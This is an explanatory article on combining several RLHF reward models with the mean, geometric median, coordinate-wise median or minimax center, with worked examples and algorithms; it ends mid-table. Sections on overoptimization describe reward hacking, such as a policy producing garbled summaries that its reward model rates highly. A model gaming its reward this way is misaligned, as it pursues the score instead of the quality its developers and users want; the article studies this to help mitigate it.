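# Combining several reward models: the mean, the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the minimax center

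## What is a reward model, and why combine several?

A reward model, usually trained on human comparisons, gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Chatbot developers use these scores to steer the language model that writes the answers towards answers people like. Reward models make mistakes, but two of them rarely make exactly the same ones, so developers sometimes train several and combine their scores. To do this they need an aggregation rule, which is a function that takes the outputs of several reward models and returns one output of the same kind. The obvious choice is the mean, or average, and three alternatives are the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the minimax center. These four rules treat outliers differently, and whether a rule should suppress or protect an outlier depends on why the reward models disagree.

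### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. In early 2023, training a chatbot after pretraining mostly meant RLHF. Developers now also use other methods at that stage, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF is for tasks without checkable answers. Lambert's example is choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which is purely a matter of preference.

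The preferences usually come as comparisons, because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to various language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent news. GPT-4's answer was preferred. The record contains the prompt, the two answers and which one was preferred, but no scores.

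The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, gets from winners to scores. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their qualities:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. To build a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

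Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so scores of 1 and 3 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 101 and 103. Each reward model can therefore carry an arbitrary offset for each prompt. The offsets don't change how a single reward model, or the mean of several, ranks the answers to a prompt, because they add the same constant to every answer's score. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that taking the median or the minimum of several models' scores becomes meaningless, since the result may reflect only the offsets. To fix this, they added a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

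### Optimizing against the score

In RLHF the language model under training goes by the name of policy. The policy should earn high reward without drifting too far from the model it started as, which already writes fluent text. Most implementations therefore maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average log ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, taken over answers sampled from the policy. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

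This problem has an exact solution. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study what goes wrong when the reward is imperfect. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With $\lambda = 1$, an extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other answers. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. The factor is the same when the extra point comes from the reward model's error, so a weak penalty amplifies mistakes exponentially.

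One can also optimize without changing the policy by using best-of-*n*, which samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The usual formula for its drift is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.8 for 16 samples and 8.0 for 8,192, so the computation needed grows far faster than the drift. On one safety task and one summarization task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-*n* came close to the largest reward gain theoretically possible for a given drift, while two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms fell well short. Much of the research on combining reward models uses best-of-*n* because it works well and is simple.

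### Overoptimization

Suppose a reward model scores summaries sensibly, except that it gives the highest scores to one kind of garbled summary, which the policy writes once in a thousand attempts. With best-of-4, a garbled summary appears for 0.4% of prompts. For nearly all the others, the reward model picks a good summary out of the four, so quality improves. With best-of-5,000, a garbled summary appears for 99% of prompts and is chosen whenever it appears, so quality collapses even though the reward has kept rising.

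Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, means raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert notes that it differs from ordinary overfitting because the policy does get better at what the reward model measures. The problem is that the reward model measures quality imperfectly.

Real cases closely resemble the invented one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing against one reward model to varying degrees, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. For a post about a landlord who had not repaired a fridge for a month, an over-optimized policy wrote a summary that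 began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended with "pls halp". Its summaries of very different posts followed nearly the same template.

Asking people about every answer is expensive, so most later experiments follow the set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges and labels comparisons. Smaller "proxy" reward models learn from those labels, and the experimenter optimizes against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score typically rises with roughly the square root of the drift, then flattens or falls.

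Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain that grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted drift. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further drift adds no gain and risks harm. By this scaling, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 doubles $\log M$ but raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-*n* up to 8,192, and the predicted curve fitted the results closely. For their smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns.

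### When disagreement is error

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. This might make one model's mistakes harder to exploit if the others make different mistakes. For example, if one model wrongly gives a garbled summary a high score, the others might still score it low.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models differ when only the random seed changes. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each copy for every task, using a different seed each time. On held-out comparisons resembling the training data, the 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate. For summaries at the largest size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their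 top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. The models were trained on the same human judgments, so their disagreement about unfamiliar answers came from the random seeds rather than from differences in human values.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that takes less compute. It fine-tunes five copies of one pretrained model on identical data, changing only the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. Developers can also vary the training data or the base model. In all these ensembles, the members are noisy estimates of a single target, so disagreement between them is error.

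Under that reading, averaging is easy to justify. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that if the reward models are independent draws whose errors cancel on average, a policy trained on their mean approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward. The gap shrinks like one over the square root of the number of models, so using four times as many models halves it. But the errors may not cancel. If every model overrates long answers, averaging them doesn't remove the bias, however many there are. Coste and colleagues also warn that in a small ensemble, one model that greatly overestimates an answer can pull up the mean.

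### When disagreement is legitimate

Another, quite different reason to have several reward models is that they may represent different people or groups. For example, one might be trained on nurses' preferences and another on lawyers'. The models then have no single correct target. Two users can disagree without either being mistaken, as when a detailed answer pleases one and seems too verbose to the other, an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

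In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual votes from two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then read samples of these cases and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per case. Outright errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24% of the sampled cases, and differences over length played a part in 38% and 44%. In one example of a difference in length, a person had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long.

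The sorting rests on a few hundred examples, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately about the causes. Most of the disagreements they found were also about taste in length and layout rather than moral values, although refusals on safety grounds did divide annotators in one of the datasets. Still, these cases make it hard to attribute disagreement mostly to carelessness. Reward models trained in the usual way favored one answer about as decisively when annotators were split as when they agreed. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe the result as a majoritarian compromise that can marginalize minority perspectives. They treat the problem as one of social choice, the theory of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. On this view, somebody must also decide whose preferences count. Wu and Bodhwani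 (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, insist on separating that question from what the model should do with the disagreement.

Annotators typically agree with one another 60% to 75% of the time, and the disagreement could come from mistakes or from real differences in preference. Coste and colleagues imitated it in some of their experiments by flipping a random 25% of the labels, which treats all disagreement as error. This is a fair test of robustness to accidental errors, but it provides little information about people who disagree consistently, because random flips are scattered everywhere, while a group that dislikes long answers will vote against them every time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds a third possibility, that an annotator has no preference and picks an answer anyway.

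### Four rules and one example

When four of five reward models agree closely and the other is far away, the best way to combine them can depend on what they represent. If they are five training runs aimed at one target, the outlier has probably gone wrong, and a good rule should nearly ignore it. If they represent five communities, ignoring the outlier leaves a fifth of the constituents with no say. A rule that always looks after the least satisfied party is attractive for communities, but with training runs it lets the most broken run determine the result. The scores alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

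Each rule treats the reward models' outputs as points and combines them into a single point. The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the outputs. The geometric median minimizes the sum of straight-line distances to them. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately. The minimax center minimizes the largest distance to any output.

Coordinates come in when a reward model scores more than one quality. Take a single answer that five reward models rate on helpfulness and harmlessness, where the first four ratings are fixed and the fifth varies:

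| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2 |
| Fifth | varies | varies |

The fifth rating can take any value. If it is far above the others on harmlessness, it could have come from a failed training run, a community that cares about harmlessness more than anything else, or someone who has learned that exaggerating works to their advantage.

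## What does each rule compute?

The four rules are easiest to compare as formulas. Let $a_1,\dots,a_N$ be the outputs of $N$ reward models, each a list of $d$ numbers, and let $z$ be a candidate for the combined output. Write $\lVert z-a_i\rVert$ for the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between them. Each rule returns the $z$ that minimizes one of these quantities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean:} &\quad \sum_i \lVert z-a_i\rVert^2 \\
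\text{geometric median:} &\quad \sum_i \lVert z-a_i\rVert \\
\text{coordinate-wise median:} &\quad \sum_i \sum_k \lvert z_k-a_{ik}\rvert \\
\text{minimax center:} &\quad \max_i \lVert z-a_i\rVert
\end{aligned}$$

The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the ratings, so distant ratings have a lot of influence on it. A rating 10 units away contributes 100 to the sum, while a rating one unit away contributes 1. The geometric median uses unsquared distances, so the same two ratings contribute 10 and 1. The coordinate-wise median also uses unsquared distances but measures them along the axes, so a rating that differs by 3 on helpfulness and 4 on harmlessness is 7 away instead of 5. The minimax center depends only on the farthest ratings.

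Minimizing the sum of absolute differences gives a median. Raising $z$ slightly in one coordinate increases its distance from every lower score and decreases its distance from every higher score by the same amount. The sum therefore falls as long as more scores lie above $z$ than below, and it stops falling at the middle score. The coordinates don't interact, so each one can be solved separately. When every reward model returns a single number, both medians become the ordinary median, and the minimax center becomes the midrange, halfway between the lowest and the highest score.

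Two of these rules have other names that can mislead. Statisticians often call the geometric median the "L1-median", as Vardi and Zhang do in *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth*, but the coordinate-wise median minimizes what mathematicians call L1 distance. The minimax center is also called the "Chebyshev center", a term that can instead mean the center of the largest ball that fits inside a region.

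### The running example

With the first four ratings fixed at (0,2), (2,0), (2,4) and (2,2), the rules give these results for two choices of the fifth:

| Rule | Fifth rating (3,2) | Fifth rating (10,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.8, 2) | (3.2, 2) |
| Geometric median | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Minimax center | (2, 2) | (5, 2) |

When the fifth rating is (3,2), the helpfulness scores are 0, 2, 2, 2 and 3, with a mean of 1.8 and a median of 2. Raising the 3 to 10 increases the mean by 1.4 but leaves the median at 2. The minimax center moves the most. It starts at (2,2), the center of a circle of radius 2 that covers all five ratings, including the two farthest apart, (2,0) and (2,4). When the fifth rating becomes (10,2), the circle must stretch from helpfulness 0 to 10, so its center moves to (5,2), even though four of the five reward models gave a helpfulness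 score of 2 or less.

### Origins

The geometric median and the minimax center began as geometry problems. In the early 1600s Pierre de Fermat asked for the point with the smallest total distance to three given points, and Evangelista Torricelli found it with ruler and compass. In the early twentieth century the economist Alfred Weber generalized the problem to more points with different weights, such as finding the warehouse site with the lowest total transport cost. In 1857 James Joseph Sylvester posed the problem of finding the smallest circle around a set of points, and the center of that circle is the minimax center. The coordinate-wise median comes from statistics. *A new method for computing the projection median* traces it to Hayford, as an early attempt to extend the median to several dimensions.

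### The geometric median as a balance of pulls

Imagine a board with a hole at each rating. A string runs through each hole, all the strings meet in one knot on top, and equal weights hang from their lower ends. Without friction, the knot settles at the geometric median. Every string pulls equally hard however long it is, which El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, sum up as "one voter, one vote with a unit force". In symbols, the knot rests where

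$$\sum_i \frac{a_i-z}{\lVert a_i-z\rVert}=0.$$

Setting the gradient of the total distance to zero shows that, if the geometric median $z$ is not itself one of the ratings, the unit vectors pointing from $z$ towards the ratings sum to zero. Each rating therefore pulls on $z$ with the same force, however far away it is. Under the mean, each rating pulls with a force proportional to its distance from $z$. Under the coordinate-wise median, each rating pulls with unit force along every axis separately.

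If $z$ sits on a rating, that rating's arrow has no direction, but the rating can cancel a combined pull of up to one unit from the others. A rating is therefore the geometric median exactly when the combined pull of all the other ratings has length at most one. In the running example, the other four ratings pull on (2,2) from the left, right, top and bottom, and their pulls cancel. The pull from the right is the same whether the fifth rating is (3,2) or (10,2), so the geometric median stays at (2,2).

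The geometric median stays at (2,2) only when the fifth rating lies within 60 degrees of due right, because the combined pull of the other four ratings then has length at most one. A fifth rating of (2,10), which is straight up, moves the geometric median to about (1.70, 2.37), while the coordinate-wise median stays at (2,2). Moving that rating further up to (2,1000) makes little difference, since its pull barely changes direction. A later section on breakdown covers how many ratings must go wrong before this protection fails.

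For three ratings, the unit arrows cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart, so the geometric median is the point from which each side of the triangle formed by the ratings spans 120 degrees. *The Fermat-Torricelli Problem in the Light of Convex Analysis* (Nam, 2013) derives this answer, originally Torricelli's, from the same arrows. If one corner of the triangle has an angle of 120 degrees or more, no such point exists inside, and the geometric median is that corner.

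### When is there more than one answer?

All four objectives are continuous and grow without limit as $z$ moves far away, so each has a minimizer. The mean and the minimax center are always unique. *A numerical algorithm for attaining the Chebyshev bound in optimal learning* (Paruchuri and Chatterjee, 2023) gives a more general form of the following argument for the minimax center. Suppose two balls with different centers both contained every rating and had the smallest possible radius. Every rating would lie in their overlap, which fits inside a smaller ball centered at the midpoint between the two centers. This contradicts the assumption that the radius was the smallest possible.

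The median is not always unique. With an even number of scores, any value between the two middle ones minimizes the total distance to the scores, and the usual convention is to take the midpoint. For example, every number from 0 to 1 has the same total distance to the scores 0 and 1. With several coordinates, the tied answers of the coordinate-wise median can fill a box.

The geometric median is unique unless all the ratings lie on one line. On a line it is the ordinary median, so it can tie only when the number of ratings is even. Ties are therefore rare, but when the ratings nearly lie on a line, small score changes can move the median a long way. For example, four ratings with (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores of (0,0), (1,0.01), (3,0.02) and (4,0) form a very flat quadrilateral. Their geometric median is where the diagonals cross, because the pulls from opposite corners cancel there,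 and its helpfulness is 1.33. Swapping the harmlessness scores 0.01 and 0.02 moves it to 2.67. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the geometric median changes continuously whenever the ratings don't all lie on one line, but continuity doesn't rule out shifts this large. Reward models whose helpfulness and harmlessness scores rise and fall together could produce ratings that nearly lie on a line, and using an odd number of models makes the problem less likely.

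### The Weiszfeld iteration

Torricelli's construction doesn't extend to larger sets. Cohen, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time*, cite a proof that already for five points no general formula built from arithmetic and roots gives the answer. The standard method is therefore iterative. It is easy to derive from the balance equation: pretend that the distances in the denominators are fixed numbers, and solve for the remaining $z$. This gives

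$$z_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_i a_i/\lVert z-a_i\rVert}{\sum_i 1/\lVert z-a_i\rVert},$$

a weighted average in which each rating's weight is one divided by its distance from the current guess. Moving the guess changes the distances, so the computer recalculates the weights and repeats.

The first three ratings of the running example, (0,2), (2,0) and (2,4), show how it works. Their mean, a common starting point, is (1.333, 2). The first rating is 1.333 from the mean and gets a weight of 0.75. The other two are each 2.108 away and each get a weight of 0.474. The new helpfulness score is $2\times(0.474+0.474)/(0.75+0.474+0.474)=1.117$. By symmetry, harmlessness stays at 2 throughout.

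| Step | Helpfulness | Total distance to the three ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.333 | 5.550 |
| 1 | 1.117 | 5.489 |
| 2 | 1.011 | 5.473 |
| 3 | 0.951 | 5.468 |
| Limit | 0.845 | 5.464 |

Each later step removes about a third of the remaining error. The steps converge to a point quite different from (2,2), which is both the coordinate-wise median and the minimax center of these three ratings.

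The total distance falls at every step for a simple reason. The weighted average minimizes a weighted sum of squares,

$$h(z)=\sum_i \frac{\lVert z-a_i\rVert^2}{\lVert x-a_i\rVert},$$

where $x$ is the current guess. Let $f$ stand for the total distance. Putting $z=x$ gives $h(x)=f(x)$. For any numbers $a$ and $b>0$, the inequality $(a-b)^2\ge 0$ rearranges to $a^2/b\ge 2a-b$, and adding this up over the ratings gives $h(z)\ge 2f(z)-f(x)$. If the new guess $z$ differs from $x$, then $h(z)<h(x)=f(x)$. Combining the two inequalities gives $2f(z)-f(x)<f(x)$, so $f(z)<f(x)$.

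The Hungarian mathematician Endre Weiszfeld published his method for computing the geometric median in 1937, aged 16. *Weiszfeld's Method* (Beck and Sabach, 2014) recounts that he was trying to prove a theorem and had never heard the word "algorithm". Several researchers later reinvented the method. When one of them, Harold Kuhn, presented his discovery in Budapest, an audience member wrote "VAZSONYI", the name Weiszfeld had since adopted, on the blackboard.

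### Landing on a data point

Weiszfeld overlooked that his formula divides by zero when a guess lands exactly on a rating. Kuhn gave an example with six points at (−2,0), (−1,0), (1,0), (2,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). Their geometric median is the origin, by symmetry, but starting at about (1.621, 0) leads in one step to (1,0), which is a data point and the wrong answer. Kuhn believed that such bad starting points could always be listed one by one. Chandrasekaran and Tamir disproved this in 1989 with five points for which a circle of starting points leads to the wrong answer. Beck and Sabach note that the method doesn't land on data points in practice, so the problem is mostly theoretical, but fixing it takes little extra work.

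Vardi and Zhang changed what the method does when the guess lands on a rating. Their version adds up the unit vectors pointing from that rating to the others. If the sum has length $r$ of at most one, the rating is the geometric median and the search stops. Otherwise, the method computes the usual weighted average without that rating and moves a fraction $1-1/r$ of the way there. They proved that this version converges from every starting point. Beck and Sabach use a similar step only at the start. They begin at the rating with the smallest total distance to the others and move off it if it isn't the geometric median. Every later guess has a smaller total distance to the ratings than any rating does, so the search never lands on one again.

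*ROPOLL*, a 2026 paper by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky on panels of AI judges, applies the geometric median to vectors of scores. Its cruder fix for division by zero is to replace any distance below a tiny threshold with the threshold itself. If the guess lands exactly on a rating that isn't the median, the next step is so small that the algorithm may stop there. *ROPOLL* starts from the mean of the judges' scores, which could coincide with one judge's ratings because judges often give whole-number scores. The test on the other ratings' combined pull would catch a stop at the wrong rating.

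### How long does it take?

Computing the mean takes about $Nd$ additions. Computing the coordinate-wise median takes about $N\log N$ operations per coordinate by sorting the scores, or a number proportional to $N$ with a faster method for finding the middle score. Each Weiszfeld step for the geometric median takes about $Nd$ operations, so the total depends on the number of steps.

Acharya and colleagues say that reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes $O(\log(1/\epsilon))$ steps, which means that each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the error. They attribute this to Vardi and Zhang, whose paper proves convergence but no such rate. The rate fails for some sets of ratings that don't lie on a line. Nam shows that near a rating, each step multiplies the distance to that rating by roughly the length of the combined pull of the others. When that length is zero, as at (2,2) in the running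 example, convergence is extremely fast. Starting from the mean with the fifth rating at (3,2), helpfulness goes from 1.8 to 1.962 to 1.998 in two steps. When the length is exactly one, as at a 120-degree corner of a triangle, the fraction of the error removed by each step shrinks towards zero. Beck and Sabach give a weaker guarantee, that with their choice of starting point, the total distance after $k$ steps exceeds the minimum by at most a constant divided by $k$.

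The time needed to compute the geometric median hardly matters for a handful of ratings. Acharya and colleagues estimate that combining up to 20 judges' scores on up to five qualities takes microseconds, while each judge needs seconds of GPU time to score. For very large problems, Cohen and colleagues found an algorithm that takes $O(Nd\log^3(N/\epsilon))$ time for $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, so its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the data. It finds a point whose total distance to the others is within a factor $1+\epsilon$ of the smallest possible. They also give a method that samples the points at random and takes $O(d/\epsilon^2)$ time however many points there are, which is useful when a rough answer is enough.

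### Finding the smallest enclosing ball

The minimax center is the center of the smallest ball that contains all the ratings. In two dimensions, this ball is a circle, and either two ratings lie at opposite ends of a diameter or at least three lie on its edge. Five distinct ratings form ten pairs and ten triples, so there are at most 20 circles to check, and the right one is the smallest that contains all five ratings. With the fifth rating at (10,2), that circle has (0,2) and (10,2) at opposite ends of a diameter.

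In $d$ dimensions, up to $d+1$ ratings can be needed to fix the ball, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to check. The problem can also be written as minimizing a number $t$ subject to $\lVert z-a_i\rVert\le t$ for every rating. Standard software solves this convex optimization problem efficiently to any desired accuracy. A finite list of ratings under Euclidean distance is much easier to handle than the broader class of problems that Paruchuri and Chatterjee discuss, which includes other kinds of distance and restrictions on where the center may lie. They warn that the time to find a Chebyshev center in that class can grow exponentially with the dimension.

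A simple method approximates the minimax center without special software. It starts at any rating, moves halfway to the farthest rating, then a third of the way to whichever rating is now farthest, then a quarter, and so on. Starting from (2,2) with the fifth rating at (10,2), helpfulness goes 2, 6, 4, 5.5, 4.4, 5.33, and the swings around 5 gradually shrink. Each step takes about $Nd$ operations, like a Weiszfeld step.

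The minimax center is easier to compute if the distance between two ratings is their largest difference on any single coordinate. The midrange of each coordinate, halfway between its lowest and highest scores, then minimizes the largest distance. The result can differ from the Euclidean minimax center. With the fifth rating at (3,2), the midranges are (1.5, 2), while the Euclidean minimax center is (2,2). The result may also not be unique. Here the harmlessness scores run from 0 to 4, so the largest distance is at least 2 for any center, and with harmlessness at 2, any helpfulness score from 1 to 2 does equally well. Below, "minimax center" always means the Euclidean version.

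### Leaving the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of ratings consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. For three ratings, it is the triangle with those ratings as its corners. The coordinate-wise median can fall outside the hull, although one would expect any sensible compromise to lie inside it.

Suppose three reward models score an answer on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). On each quality the scores are 0, 0 and 1, so the coordinate-wise median is (0,0,0). By symmetry, the other three rules all return (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). El-Mhamdi and colleagues use these three points to show that the coordinate-wise median can fall outside the convex hull. Each model's scores add up to 1, but the coordinate-wise median's add up to 0, because the rule takes the median of each quality separately and each time drops the single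 1, which comes from a different model.

The origin does minimize the coordinate-wise median's objective, the sum of absolute differences to the three ratings. That sum is 3 from the origin and 4 from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Straight-line distances reverse the order, totaling 3 from the origin and about 2.45 from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Taking midranges also fails to preserve the total score on which the ratings agree, but the result is too high instead of too low. It gives (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), whose scores add up to 1.5.

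The mean, the geometric median and the minimax center always lie in the hull. The mean does because it is a weighted average of the ratings. The geometric median minimizes the sum of the distances to the ratings, and the minimax center minimizes the largest distance. Moving a point from outside the hull to the nearest point in it shortens the distance to every rating, so neither minimum can lie outside. With only two qualities, the coordinate-wise median also stays in the hull if ties go to the midpoint, so under that convention it can leave the hull only when there are at least three qualities.

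### Rotating the axes and changing the units

The order of the reward models doesn't affect the output of any of the four rules. If every score shifts by the same amount, or is multiplied by the same positive number, the output changes in the same way. The rules differ in how their outputs change when the axes are rotated or the units of a single quality change.

Rotating the score vectors rotates their mean, geometric median and minimax center in the same way, because rotation leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged. The coordinate-wise median may not rotate with them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of (0,0), (1,2) and (2,1), whose coordinate-wise median is (1,1). If developers instead record the sum and difference of the two scores, which turns the axes by 45 degrees and changes the scale, the sums are 0, 3 and 3 and the differences are 0, −1 and 1. Their medians, 3 and 0, correspond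 to (1.5, 1.5) in the original scores. Developers are unlikely to rotate helpfulness and harmlessness by accident, but they do add them into an overall score, and here the median total is 3 while the medians of the two qualities add up to 2.

Changing one quality's units is a more practical concern. It doesn't matter to the mean or the coordinate-wise median, because both treat each coordinate separately. The geometric median and the minimax center combine the coordinates into one distance, so stretching one of them changes which ratings count as far away. Take the first three ratings of the running example again, (0,2), (2,0) and (2,4), and suppose that only the harmlessness scale changes. The table gives the combined helpfulness score:

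| Rule | Harmlessness halved | Unchanged | Harmlessness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Geometric median | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Minimax center | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |

The helpfulness scores are 0, 2 and 2 in every column, but grading harmlessness out of 20 instead of 10 would lower the geometric median's helpfulness from 0.85 to 0. Doubling the harmlessness scores widens the angle at the first rating from 90 to 127 degrees, and the geometric median equals that rating whenever the angle is at least 120 degrees.

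Acharya and colleagues list "affine equivariance" among the geometric median's properties, a term that normally includes stretching single axes. Their proof covers only shifts, rotations and reflections, and the table shows that it can't extend to such stretching. Vardi and Zhang suggest first rescaling the data with a robust estimate of how the coordinates vary together. That makes sense for a large data set, but five ratings are too few for a reliable estimate. With a small ensemble, someone has to choose the units. Under the geometric median or the minimax center, this choice also determines how much a point of harmlessness counts against a point of helpfulness.

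## Should the rule be applied to single scores, score vectors or whole reward functions?

If each reward model gives an answer a single number, the two medians are the same and the minimax center is the midrange. For scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, the mean is 4, both medians are 2 and the midrange is 6.5. The medians can differ only when each reward model contributes several numbers. These could be ratings of one answer on several qualities, as in the running example, or scores for several candidate answers. They could also be the parameters of a reward formula, or a whole reward function, which gives a score for every possible prompt and answer.

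Eisenstein and colleagues take the median of single scores, while Acharya and colleagues take the geometric median of ratings on several qualities. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) estimates a reward function for each person but combines the scores separately for each answer, using a formula that can emphasize the lowest or the highest score. A result about "the median" in one of these settings may not hold in another.

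### Scores for several answers

Suppose three reward models score answers A, B and C to one prompt, and their scores are directly comparable. Each model is then a point with three coordinates, one per answer. The coordinate-wise median takes the median score for each answer separately. The geometric median is an average of the three points, each weighted by one over its distance from the geometric median, as in the Weiszfeld iteration. If the geometric median coincides with one of the points, that point gets all the weight.

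| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Second model | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Third model | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Geometric median | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The mean and the coordinate-wise median favor B, but the geometric median favors A. Without C, the geometric median would also favor B, because two of the three points would coincide at (0,1). Adding C therefore reverses its choice between A and B, even though C doesn't win under any of these rules. The first two models' scores for C are so far apart that the third model's point lies almost between theirs. The angle at that point is about 155 degrees, and the geometric median sits there if the angle is at least 120 degrees, so it ranks A above B, as only the third model does.

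This is a problem for best-of-*n*, where the candidates are a random sample. Two answers could swap ranks because the language model happened to produce a third that the reward models disagree about. The minimax center has the same weakness. In this example, it scores A and B equally without C but scores B higher when C is included. The mean and the coordinate-wise median avoid this because they compute each answer's combined score only from that answer's own scores.

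### Parameters and whole reward functions

Some reward models are linear: they multiply each measured feature of an answer by a weight and add up the results. Such models can be combined by their weights instead of their scores. The mean gives the same result either way, but the coordinate-wise median may not. Suppose the points (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) from the convex hull example are three models' weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Their coordinate-wise median, (0,0,0), is a reward model that scores every answer zero. Yet an answer rated 1 on all three qualities gets 1 from every model, so the median of its scores is 1. The geometric median of the weights, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), also gives this answer a score of 1.

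Neural networks are harder to combine this way, because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. But we can still compare their outputs, and define the distance between two reward functions as the root-mean-square difference between their scores over some distribution of prompts and answers. The geometric median requires only a distance, and *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013) studies it in a class of spaces that includes spaces of functions. This median is still a weighted average of the reward models, but with one set of weights for all prompts.

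These fixed weights offer little protection against a model that is wrong only occasionally. Suppose five reward models each differ from their combination by a typical distance of 1. One of them also overrates garbled answers by 20 points, and one answer in a thousand is garbled. This error raises the faulty model's distance only to about 1.13, so its weight falls from 20% to about 18%. Garbled answers gain about 3.7 points, compared with 4 under the mean. A median taken answer by answer would remove almost all of the error.

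Measuring distances over a smaller set of answers helps. If the set is 16 candidates for one prompt and one of them is garbled, the faulty model's weight falls to about 5% and the garbled answer gains about one point. But then the weights depend on the candidates, as in the example with A, B and C. For an ensemble that gives one overall score per answer, taking the median of each answer's scores therefore looks like the better choice, because optimization selects for these rare errors. But it requires the models' scores to be comparable.

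### The offset problem

Scores from Bradley–Terry reward models are usually not comparable, because each model can carry an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Suppose three models score answers A and B like this:

| | A, raw | B, raw | A, centered | B, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second model | 5 | 6 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third model | 9 | −10 | 9.5 | −9.5 |
| Median | 5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
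| Mean | 4.67 | −1 | 2.83 | −2.83 |

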